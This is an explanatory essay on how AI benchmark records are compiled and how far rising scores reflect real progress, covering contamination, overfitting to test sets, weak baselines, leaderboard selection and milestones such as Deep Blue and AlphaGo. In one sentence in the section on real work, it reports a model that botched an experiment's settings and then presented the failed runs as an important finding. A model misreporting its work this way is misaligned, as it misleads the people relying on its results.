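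In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who was a graduate student in the late 1970s, recalls that at the end of each grant researchers would declare the old problems solved and propose harder ones. When he began to work on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), people told him that tagging and all of syntax had already been solved. Yet his colleagues welcomed the tagger he presented in 1988, because it actually worked and could withstand testing. A timeline of AI compiled from the earlier declarations would show rapid progress that never happened.

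Some early AI results were recorded as wins and losses in games, or as counts. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems from a famous logic textbook, as Epstein, Payne and colleagues (2018) recount in *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap*. That count is comparable only with the count of another program that attempted the same theorems. Information retrieval researchers used shared tests from the 1960s, scoring systems on precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that are returned). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first machine learning benchmarks to the late 1950s but describes the 1970s as a period of hibernation. That gap makes it hard to build a single data series from the 1960s to the 1990s.

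### The common task method

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, an official at DARPA, restarted funding for speech and language research by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness think that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Wayne and Fred Jelinek, a speech researcher at IBM, were the main figures behind what became known as the common task framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, list its three parts:

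1. An organiser publishes training examples together with the correct answers.
2. Competing teams enrol, and all of them try to build a system that predicts those answers.
3. A referee accepts each team's system and scores it, normally on examples that the teams have not seen.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts a public leaderboard as a further component of the modern version. The ImageNet contest had all of these.

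The method gives historians scores they can compare across teams and years. It also made research faster. Raji and colleagues report that speech and translation researchers went from getting updated results about twice a year to being able to evaluate an experiment every hour. Other fields copied the arrangement. The American government's face-recognition programme, FERET, began in 1993, and its organisers found that researchers had reported results on a common set of images for only a few earlier algorithms. In machine learning, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student, David Aha, created a repository at the University of California, Irvine, from which anyone could download datasets. Church and Hestness remember that computational linguistics papers rarely had an evaluation section in the early 1990s but usually had one a decade later.

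Readers can easily mistake an increase in testing for an increase in ability. The number of records broken per year would rise steeply through this period even if systems had improved at a constant rate, because there were more records to break.

### How a researcher builds a series

To chart the state of the art on one benchmark, a researcher must first collect results from papers, company announcements and leaderboards, and check that they use the same questions and the same metric. These results need a lot of cleaning. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found 87 metrics in one large collection for which a higher number was recorded as better on some benchmarks and worse on others.

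Next the researcher gives each system $i$ a date $d_i$ and keeps the running best of the scores $s_i$:

$$S(t)=\max_{i:\,d_i\le t}\; s_i .$$

The formula is simple, but the researcher must still decide which date to use and which scores to include. Here are four hypothetical systems.

| System | Paper | Public release | Score | Attempts per question | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jan 2021 | Jan 2021 | 50% | 1 | 10²¹ FLOP |
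| B | Jul 2021 | Jul 2022 | 62% | 1 | 10²² FLOP |
| C | Jan 2022 | Jan 2022 | 60% | 1 | 10²¹ FLOP |
| D | Jan 2023 | Jan 2023 | 74% | 10 | 10²³ FLOP |

System D gets ten attempts at each question, and its answer is marked correct if any attempt succeeds. With one attempt, like the other systems, it would score 66%. Each of the four rules is reasonable, and each gives a different history.

| Rule | Jan 2021 | Jan 2022 | Jan 2023 | Apparent trend |
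|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of paper | 50% | 62% | 74% | Steady |
| Date of release | 50% | 60% | 74% | Speeding up |
| Date of release, one attempt only | 50% | 60% | 66% | Slowing down |
| Date of release, one attempt, at most 10²¹ FLOP | 50% | 60% | 60% | Stopped |

System C never holds the record if the researcher uses paper dates, because B's paper came out six months earlier with a better score. Under release dates, C holds the record for half a year, and with a limit on compute, C is the only advance. Brundage advises speaking of several "states of the art", each with its resources stated, which amounts to drawing several of these curves instead of one.

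Which date is right depends on the question. A paper's date shows when other researchers could learn of a result, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation's notebook used the date of each paper's first version. A release date suits questions about use. Neither shows when the ability first existed. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. The date of testing is usually a poor choice for the horizontal axis. If a new laboratory tested all four invented systems in March 2023, the chart would show two years of progress as one vertical jump. Researchers should still record the test date, because an online model can change while its name stays the same.

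Errors also affect a running best unequally. A missed result can only make the curve rise too late or not far enough. A wrongly high score, perhaps caused by a typing error or a leak of test questions into the training data, stays on the curve until another result beats it. Until then, it hides every correct score that would have set a record. When time is short, it therefore makes sense to check the record-holders first, particularly those that stood for a long time.

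### The main compilations

Few people build such a series from scratch. For several years the usual starting point was Papers with Code, a website where anyone could enter a benchmark result from a publicly available paper. Facebook's AI researchers ran the site and used software to search for more papers that used the same datasets. In June 2021 it listed 4,384 datasets.

Ott and colleagues tested how complete Papers with Code was. They picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them, and read a random sample of 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen of these, or 3.84%, reported a new state of the art, which implies about 291 such papers in all. Papers with Code had records from 95, about a third. This estimate of coverage depends on only fourteen papers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 20% to 54%. The omissions may matter less than the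 estimate suggests, since another analysis of the site found that most of the missing papers had few citations. Even so, a curve drawn from the site's records would probably have some of its steps in the wrong place.

Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. The older record survives because Ott and colleagues had put a cleaned version of a July 2022 copy in a public archive. Anyone continuing a series past the closure has to find the later results elsewhere.

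Stanford University's annual *AI Index* instead uses a few benchmarks for each type of task, chosen by its editors, and compares the best systems with human performance. The 2021 edition found that gains in computer vision were flattening while language systems were improving faster than the tests used to measure them. A short list is easier to check than thousands of volunteer entries, but it depends more on the editors' choices, and they have reason to replace a benchmark once its scores stop improving.

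Epoch AI's database is organised by model rather than by test, and its most useful columns list training compute, dates and developers. Its curated list of "notable" models includes systems for reasons such as a state-of-the-art result, many citations or wide use. These criteria suit a study of the frontier, but they mean researchers cannot use the list to learn how often ambitious projects fail.

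### A map of 3,765 benchmarks

Ott and colleagues used Papers with Code to survey the whole population of benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. They covered 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks. Only about half of the benchmarks, 1,935, had results from at least three different dates.

The analysis of curve shapes included only benchmarks with at least five records spread over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks, about one in six. They produced 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks use several metrics, and a clustering program sorted the curves by shape.

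| Shape of the state-of-the-art curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The bursts matter for forecasting because more than a fifth of the curves would have looked like dead ends for much of their history. The flat group is harder to interpret because the curve looks the same whether systems reached the ceiling, the methods stalled, or researchers lost interest.

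The way the study measured gains makes this harder to sort out. To compare benchmarks with different metrics, Ott and colleagues divided each gain by the total gain to date:

$$r_i=\frac{R_i-R_{i-1}}{M-A},$$

where $R_i$ is the $i$-th record, $A$ the first result and $M$ the latest. In the invented example, dated by release, the records are 50, 60, 62 and 74, so the relative gains are 0.42, 0.08 and 0.50. They always add up to 1. A benchmark that researchers abandoned at 74% therefore looks as complete as one on which systems reached 99%. Ott and colleagues chose this method because nobody had worked out realistic floors and ceilings for thousands of tests. It suits their purpose, which was to see when activity happened, but it can't show how much of a problem remained unsolved.

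The study found that the creation of new language benchmarks sped up sharply between 2015 and 2018 and slowed in 2020. From 2019, many existing benchmarks saw no new records or no results at all. Among language datasets that first appeared in the collection in 2018, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as the other 78%. These counts describe research in which teams usually built a system for a particular task. They predate the period in which a developer could run one general language model on dozens of benchmarks and publish all the scores on the day of release.

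### Academic tests and the best models

Since general models took over, historians have also had the problem that many published evaluations test models well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured this gap. They searched a large index of academic papers for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. An automatic classifier kept 18,574 that evaluated such models. They then subtracted each tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

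The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scores 149.9. At that pace, the median paper was about a year behind. The gap grew by about 4.07 points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the tests are dated. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. If the estimated dates are too late, the comparison uses frontier models that didn't exist at the time of the tests, which inflates the gap. Researchers who report their test dates may also be more careful to choose recent models. The direction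 of the result is secure, but the gap could easily be much smaller than 10 points.

Old models are only part of the problem. Some researchers tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available, and many did not report settings that affect the score. Among full-text papers on models with a switchable reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Just over half of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model.

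Averaging the scores in the academic literature would therefore give a curve that starts below the frontier and, if the estimated growth in the gap is right, rises about four points a year more slowly. A running best, which tracks the highest score reported so far, is less affected because only one team has to test the best model for the record to be right.

### Who makes the tests

Sociologists have also used Papers with Code to study where benchmarks come from. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined 43,140 uses of datasets in papers. Over half were of datasets from twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies.

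To measure concentration within a task, they used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. If papers use $n$ datasets $x_1,\dots,x_n$ times each, with mean $\bar{x}$, then

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}},\qquad G_s=\frac{n}{n-1}\,G,$$

where $G_s$ corrects for small numbers. It is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. A task with three datasets that papers use seven times, twice and once has a $G_s$ of 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. A statistical model that allowed for the size and age of each task put the rise since 2015 at 0.113. Language tasks showed a weaker trend, or perhaps none.

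Researchers also borrow datasets from other tasks. In half of computer vision communities, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved data created for a different task. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Borrowing isn't always a mistake, and Koch and colleagues don't say it is. But a series of results may be long and well populated because the dataset was famous, rather than because it was a good test of the task in the series title.

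### Do benchmarks steer the research they record?

Researchers have a reason to work on whatever reviewers will recognise. Church complained in *Emerging trends* (2017) that the literature was turning into "a giant leaderboard", with better numbers and less insight. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work with AI and found that the mere existence of a benchmark could make an academic subfield grow. If so, a benchmark record partly shows where researchers put their effort, and progress may have been slow on tasks without a popular test because few people were working on them.

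Koch and Peterson go further, arguing that benchmarking turned AI into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger neural networks. When a contest is scored only on accuracy, a method gains nothing by being cheap or easy to explain. Neural networks gain accuracy fairly reliably with more data and computing power, so they were bound to do well as both grew. Researchers who need a record score to publish will also choose to make small improvements to a proven method rather than try a new idea that may do worse at first. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their finding that several once-common approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded rapidly from around 2014.

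The timing fits their account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that researchers dropped these methods because neural networks worked better on problems they cared about. Distinguishing between the two would require a comparable field that adopted neural networks without a benchmarking culture, and there is no good candidate.

Benchmarks also protect unfashionable ideas that start out better than the best existing method, even if they may well discourage those that start out worse. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around neural networks before ImageNet. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept them without a striking result on a test that everyone understood. Reviewers judging by taste could have gone on ignoring AlexNet, but they couldn't easily dismiss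 its lead of almost ten percentage points.

Koch and Peterson write that the field made its most dramatic progress after outsiders took over its agenda and imposed narrow benchmarks, and largely because they did. Shared datasets let small groups compete without paying to collect and label their own data, and a common score let strangers agree quickly on which methods worked. Despite their complaints, Church and Hestness do not want to go back to the time before benchmarking, when they remember reviewers giving high marks to papers from their own school.

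How much progress the tests caused is uncertain. Koch and Peterson's interviewees included the DARPA officials and government scientists who introduced formal evaluation, and people tend to judge their own reforms favourably. Computers also became much faster over the same decades, which may explain some of the progress. In 2001, the information-retrieval pioneer Karen Sparck Jones noted the claim that DARPA's evaluations had significantly raised performance, but cautioned in *Automatic language and information processing* that these laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions.

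### What never entered the record

Failed attempts are the largest omission. Epstein and colleagues note that AI conferences commonly reject papers that offer no technical advance over existing systems, so a team that falls short of the record often has nothing to publish. This hides how much effort each success took, and it can also make progress look faster than it was. *Position* (2026), an essay on research incentives, points out that random variation between training runs can be larger than the gains that papers report. Suppose that many teams have equally good methods and their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of ten teams will on average score 0.8 points above the true level, and the best of a hundred 1.3 points above it. The top score on a benchmark will therefore rise slightly as more teams try it, even if their methods are no better.

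Abandoned tasks cause a different bias. Suppose that scores rise by ten points a year on half of all benchmarks and don't move on the rest, which researchers then drop. The true average is five points a year, but a historian who studies only the benchmarks still in use will find ten. Ott and colleagues' percentages for curve shapes come from the one benchmark in six with enough results to plot, so they probably don't apply to AI research as a whole. Some series can't be extended because the data is no longer available. The creators of MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, two widely used face-recognition datasets, withdrew them, the second after a dispute over privacy.

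Unpublished models make the record lag behind actual progress rather than overstate it. A company may use a system internally for months or never release it, so the public state of the art is a lower bound on what existed at the time. Developers are also disclosing less about the models they do publish. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 *AI Index*, which reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40.

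Finally, a good deal of useful work never produces a score. Epstein and colleagues counted phrases such as "we propose" and "we examine" in the abstracts of 7,241 papers from a leading machine learning conference between 1987 and 2017. By this crude measure, papers that introduced new models multiplied much faster than papers that only studied existing ones. A study that explains why a method works does not appear on a state-of-the-art curve, even if later records depend on it. Some practical problems are also missing because nobody has made a test for them. Ott and colleagues cite a study that compared what doctors wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks and found no benchmarks for some of the most urgent requests, including help with documentation and paperwork.

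## Do rising benchmark scores show that systems really improved?

Even a complete, correctly dated record of benchmark scores can show progress that never happened, because developers can raise a score without building a better system. Researchers have audited several long series of results to see how much of the apparent gain was real. The share ranged from almost none, over a decade of work on search engines, to nearly all, in image recognition.

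### Questions the model has already seen

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Language models train on vast amounts of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web or come from it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier ones. This reuse makes contamination more likely.

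If a model remembers the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and can solve a fraction $a$ of the rest, its score is

$$s = c+(1-c)\,a .$$

If a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions and has memorized the answers to a fifth of a test's questions, it will score 68%. A successor that is no more able but has memorized two fifths of the answers will score 76%, and a chart of their scores will show a gain of eight points.

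Researchers usually check this by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls. The new questions may be harder or easier, though, so the comparison needs a control. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's researchers tried this with a video game. *Slay the Spire* is nearly ten years old and models have been trained on a lot of text about it, while its sequel came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players also do better there, winning an estimated 95% of runs, against 85% in the original. The human players' odds of winning were 3.4 times as high in the sequel, and Astra's were 2.6 times as high. If Astra had relied mainly on text about the original, it should have fallen much further behind the human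 players in the sequel. Human players are an imperfect control, since they have also had years to practise the original.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on it. They try many versions, score each on the same questions and keep the best, so the versions they keep gradually come to fit the quirks of those questions. Researchers had been doing this with ImageNet for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, the source of the original photographs, using images uploaded in a similar period and giving crowd workers the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, and then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new tests.

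Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error $L_S$ on the old test and its error $L_{S'}$ on the new one into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

Here $D$ stands for all the images the original procedure might have produced, and $D'$ for all those the repeat might have produced. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two tests, and the third is chance, which accounts for about one percentage point at most with 10,000 images.

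It takes results from a series of models to tell whether tuning or a harder test caused the drop. Later models came after more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were the cause, they should have lost the most. But they lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. The table compares an early neural network with the best model in the study on each benchmark.

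| Test | Early model | Best model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | 56.5% | 82.9% | 26.4 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet, new | 44.0% | 72.2% | 28.2 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 88.5% | 98.4% | 9.9 | 2.08 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 77.5% | 95.5% | 18.0 | 1.82 |

Most of the improvement was clearly real. Progress was larger on the new images when measured in percentage points, but about a tenth smaller when measured in log-odds. The smaller log-odds gain could mean that the models were mildly tuned to the original test, or just that the new images vary more in difficulty. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison would miss any tuning that inflated every model's score equally.

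The drop seems to have come from a small difference in how people chose the images. Recht and colleagues assembled three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its category. On the set where an average of 73% of workers had picked each image, models scored 11.8 points below their original accuracy. They scored 3.2 points below it on the 85% set and 2.1 points above it on the 93% set.

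A historian can therefore trust the order of the ImageNet models, and roughly the slope of the trend, much more than any particular level. Adding results from the new test to the old series would make the best model's top-5 accuracy appear to fall from 96% to 90%, erasing about five years of measured progress. Claims that machines have overtaken people are just as fragile, because they compare levels. The model's 4% top-5 error on the old test is lower than the practised human labeller's 5.1%, but its 10% error on the new test is higher. Recht and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10, where the images that were hardest for the models were not noticeably harder for people.

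It isn't clear why years of competition caused so little overfitting to the test questions. One explanation, which draws on work by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is that researchers mostly build on changes that beat the previous record, and so learn little about individual questions. Another is that the models people actually train are too similar for anyone to find one that fits the test by luck.

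### Improvements over weak opponents

A research paper normally reports a gain over a *baseline*, an existing method used for comparison. If researchers choose weak baselines, or don't tune them properly, every paper can report an improvement while the best available system stays the same.

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of text search results on document collections from TREC, a yearly American evaluation in which teams search the same documents for the same queries. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, describes the survey, which covered 108 conference papers from 1998 to 2008 and plotted each baseline score and each "improved" score by year. Dozens of experiments claimed gains, many statistically significant, but scores on the main search task showed no upward trend. Baselines were often worse than the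 median system in the original evaluation, and only three papers reported a score above that of the best original automatic entry. Readers would have had trouble noticing the lack of progress because researchers had cut and recombined 11 basic collections into 83 different ones. Scores did improve on one task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the survey could detect progress where there was some.

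Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, thought that later writers made too much of this. The best original entries usually used a full description of what the searcher wanted, whereas many later papers used only a short title. Comparing only short-query results, they found that researchers had beaten the original record more than once on every collection, and that most published results beat it on two collections. But they agreed with the criticism of weak baselines, because in their own experiments with newer techniques, a significant gain over a weak system did not predict a similar gain over a strong one, and some techniques made strong systems worse.

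The next audit covered recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for the task. With the original code and data, they could reproduce only seven. They compared these seven networks with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and tuned each simple method with 35 trials. The networks ran with their inventors' published settings, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage, though the inventors had reported these settings as best on the same data. Six of the seven networks often lost to the simple methods. On data from the review site Epinions, one network placed the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while suggesting the most popular items to everybody did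 so 54% of the time. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

Weak baselines distort a list of claimed gains much more than they distort a running best, the highest score to date, because a running best ignores any result below the existing record. A running best of the TREC scores would have been nearly flat, correctly showing little improvement. But a running best misleads when nobody has entered the strongest old method. The curve then starts too low, and it shows apparent progress as researchers catch up with what a simple program could already do. Running the best old method on the same data, with as much tuning as the new one received, fixes both problems.

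### Choosing the best score and practising for the test

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by showing visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If all 27 had been equally good, luck would have put the highest score about two standard errors above the true level. In practice versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. A fresh round of votes would show how much, because the luck that helped the winner get picked would not carry over.

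Singh and colleagues also measured how much training on Arena data helps. When they raised its share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. The experiment shows what a developer could gain by training on this data, but it isn't evidence that any company did. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals.

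Practice of this kind makes a model better at questions like those on the test, but the higher score doesn't show that the model has improved more generally. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, which uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's success on it doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers. They also found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model can raise its score just by learning to produce that format. Rewording the questions, changing the numbers and letting a model retry badly formatted answers help show how much of a gain depends on the form of the test.

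### Errors in the answer key

Wrong answers in a benchmark's key normally lower scores, but they also limit how high a system can score by working only from the questions. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. If every broken task rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score 70%. A model that scored 80% would then have to be getting some of the expected answers from somewhere other than the question, so the extra 10 points would be evidence of contamination.

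Auditors can find many errors in a benchmark's answer key with little work by looking for questions on which strong models give the same answer and the key gives a different one, though this misses errors that the models share with the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and found 63 wrong answers in the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Those errors affect only 1.2% of the questions, which hardly matters for a model that scores 70%, but they could account for more than half of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 98%. An uncorrected key therefore makes progress at the end of a series of scores look slower than it was, and correcting the key partway through makes scores jump even though no system has changed.

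Epoch AI started auditing other people's benchmarks in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that a batch of reviews in October rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while too little had been disclosed about four others to reach a verdict.

### From test scores to real work

A score can be free of all these faults and still reflect something other than the ability the test is said to measure. The degree to which a test measures that ability is its *construct validity*. Psychologists assess it by checking whether scores correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of unrelated abilities, and whether they predict performance outside the test.

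In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read the papers that introduced the 445 benchmarks. Of these papers, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. The reviewers' judgements were only moderately consistent (an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The papers also came from academic conferences, and the few benchmarks that companies quote most may be better or worse.

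To measure work directly, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, including chart design, data analysis and planning experiments (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get and one attempt per task, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with 65% of the marks. Staff would have rejected or revised every piece of their work, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

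The result was much the same in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore lead on a score that combines many benchmarks and still not meet one employer's standard for its staff.

A test this small gives only rough averages. With 11 tasks, as in the October round, raising the score on one task from no marks to full marks moves the average by nine points. A system with a high average can also do poorly in one field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis describes 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. SemiAnalysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rates it poorly at software engineering.

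Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Dropping such tasks keeps the test useful for finding what models can't do, but anyone who compares averages from different rounds will underestimate progress, because the later averages leave out tasks that models have learned to do.

### The case for trusting benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including ones with different authors, formats and subjects. Leaks and tuning usually affect particular tests, so they don't readily explain a rise across all of them. The gains often also appear on tests that developers could not have prepared for, such as the new ImageNet photographs and the *Slay the Spire* sequel. The strongest example may be the previously unsolved mathematical problems that AI systems have recently solved, since there were no existing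 proofs to leak.

Correlation between benchmark scores is weaker evidence of improvement when the benchmarks share a fault. Most have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, and Epoch AI found that models did best on well-defined tasks and worst on open-ended ones. If developers train mainly on tasks that a program can mark, scores can rise together on all such tests and overstate the improvement elsewhere. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the curators of private tests hide part or all of the evaluation process, so outsiders can't check the questions or the marking. When curators test a model over the internet, its developer may also receive the questions.

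Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. Judging by the audits, a large gain over several years and several tests is very probably real, but a gain of a point or two on one test, or a small lead over a rival, may not be.

### How to discount a historical series

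Someone with an old benchmark record can turn these checks into a correction.

1. Plot the scores themselves, not the gains that papers claim over their baselines. To find out how much new methods contributed, add the strongest method that existed at the start and tune it properly. To find out what people could do at the time, keep the score they actually achieved.
2. Correct the answer key, remove broken questions and mark every system again from its saved answers.
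3. Replace hand-picked scores with the average of several runs, all with the same number of attempts per question.
4. Run at least one early system and one late system on new questions of the same kind. With scores $x$ on the old questions and $x'$ on the new ones, both in log-odds, the share of the gain that survives is

$$k=\frac{x'_{\text{late}}-x'_{\text{early}}}{x_{\text{late}}-x_{\text{early}}}.$$

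5. Multiply the slope of the series by $k$, and give a range for it.
6. Compare the results with real work in the same field. If they don't match, change the label on the axis, for instance from "programming ability" to "score on short programming exercises". No multiplier can turn one into the other.

For the two ImageNet models in the table, $k$ is 0.91. In an invented example, a record rises from 50% to 80% in three years, or 0.46 units of log-odds a year. If the two systems that set those scores get 45% and 68% on new questions, $k$ is 0.69 and the corrected pace is 0.32 a year. With 1,000 new questions, sampling error in the new scores alone gives a 95% range for $k$ of about 0.56 to 0.82.

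When the early systems no longer run, the only option is to use a range from audits of similar benchmarks. The ImageNet figure is a poor choice for language models because the image models in that study learned from a fixed set of training photographs, whereas a language model's training data may include the test itself.

If $k$ is constant, the whole trend is shallower but has the same shape. If contamination grew worse over the years, or companies began to practise for the test halfway through, then $k$ fell over time and part of any apparent acceleration is false. Checking for this requires testing systems from several dates on new questions, not just the earliest and latest systems.

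## What can milestones tell us about the pace of progress?

Few people can rerun an old system on new questions, so public arguments about the pace of AI usually rest on milestones. A milestone is a dated achievement, such as beating the world chess champion. People outside the field can understand it, and everyone can agree on when it happened. But the date leaves out most of the long history behind it, including the cost, the help people gave, the near misses and the number of attempts.

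### Deep Blue and the chess ratings

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. Many people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, so the result received enormous attention. A list of milestones includes the 1997 win but omits the match of February 1996, which fewer people remember. An earlier version of Deep Blue won the first game of that match but lost 4–2 overall (Internet Chess Club, 2025).

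Chess players' Elo ratings express playing strength on a logarithmic scale. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of 76%. Six games are too few to show reliably who is stronger. As a rough model, treat each game as two half-points that the players contest separately. Two equal players then each have a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, and otherwise they tie. A machine rated 100 points below the champion would win about 10% of matches, and if it played two, it would have about an 18% chance of winning at least one. As with benchmark records, more attempts tend to bring an earlier success even if the machines don't improve.

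The date when machines overtook people at chess is debatable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts it at 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. That date is uncertain because Rybka's rating came from games against other programs and may not be comparable to Kasparov's.

The ratings also show how fast programs were improving. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the top rating on the association's list rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, with no jump as large as ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association also switched to faster computers. Deep Blue ran on special hardware and isn't on the list, so these ratings can't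 show whether it was ahead of schedule. A forecast from before the match is better evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a machine would pass Kasparov's level in 1997.

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is weak evidence of how much computing power it takes to play chess at his level. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have played that well on a 1994 home computer. IBM needed a supercomputer because the chess software of the 1990s was much worse, and the milestone came in 1997 partly because IBM was willing to build one.

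### Was AlphaGo ahead of its time?

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in all five formal games, though Fan won two of five informal ones. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Between the two matches, the Future of Life Institute published *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), in which one expert called AlphaGo's methods a more significant advance than Deep Blue's, but its performance a lesser one because it had not yet beaten the best human. Some people in the field, including the creator of a leading Go program, had thought such a victory was a decade or more away.

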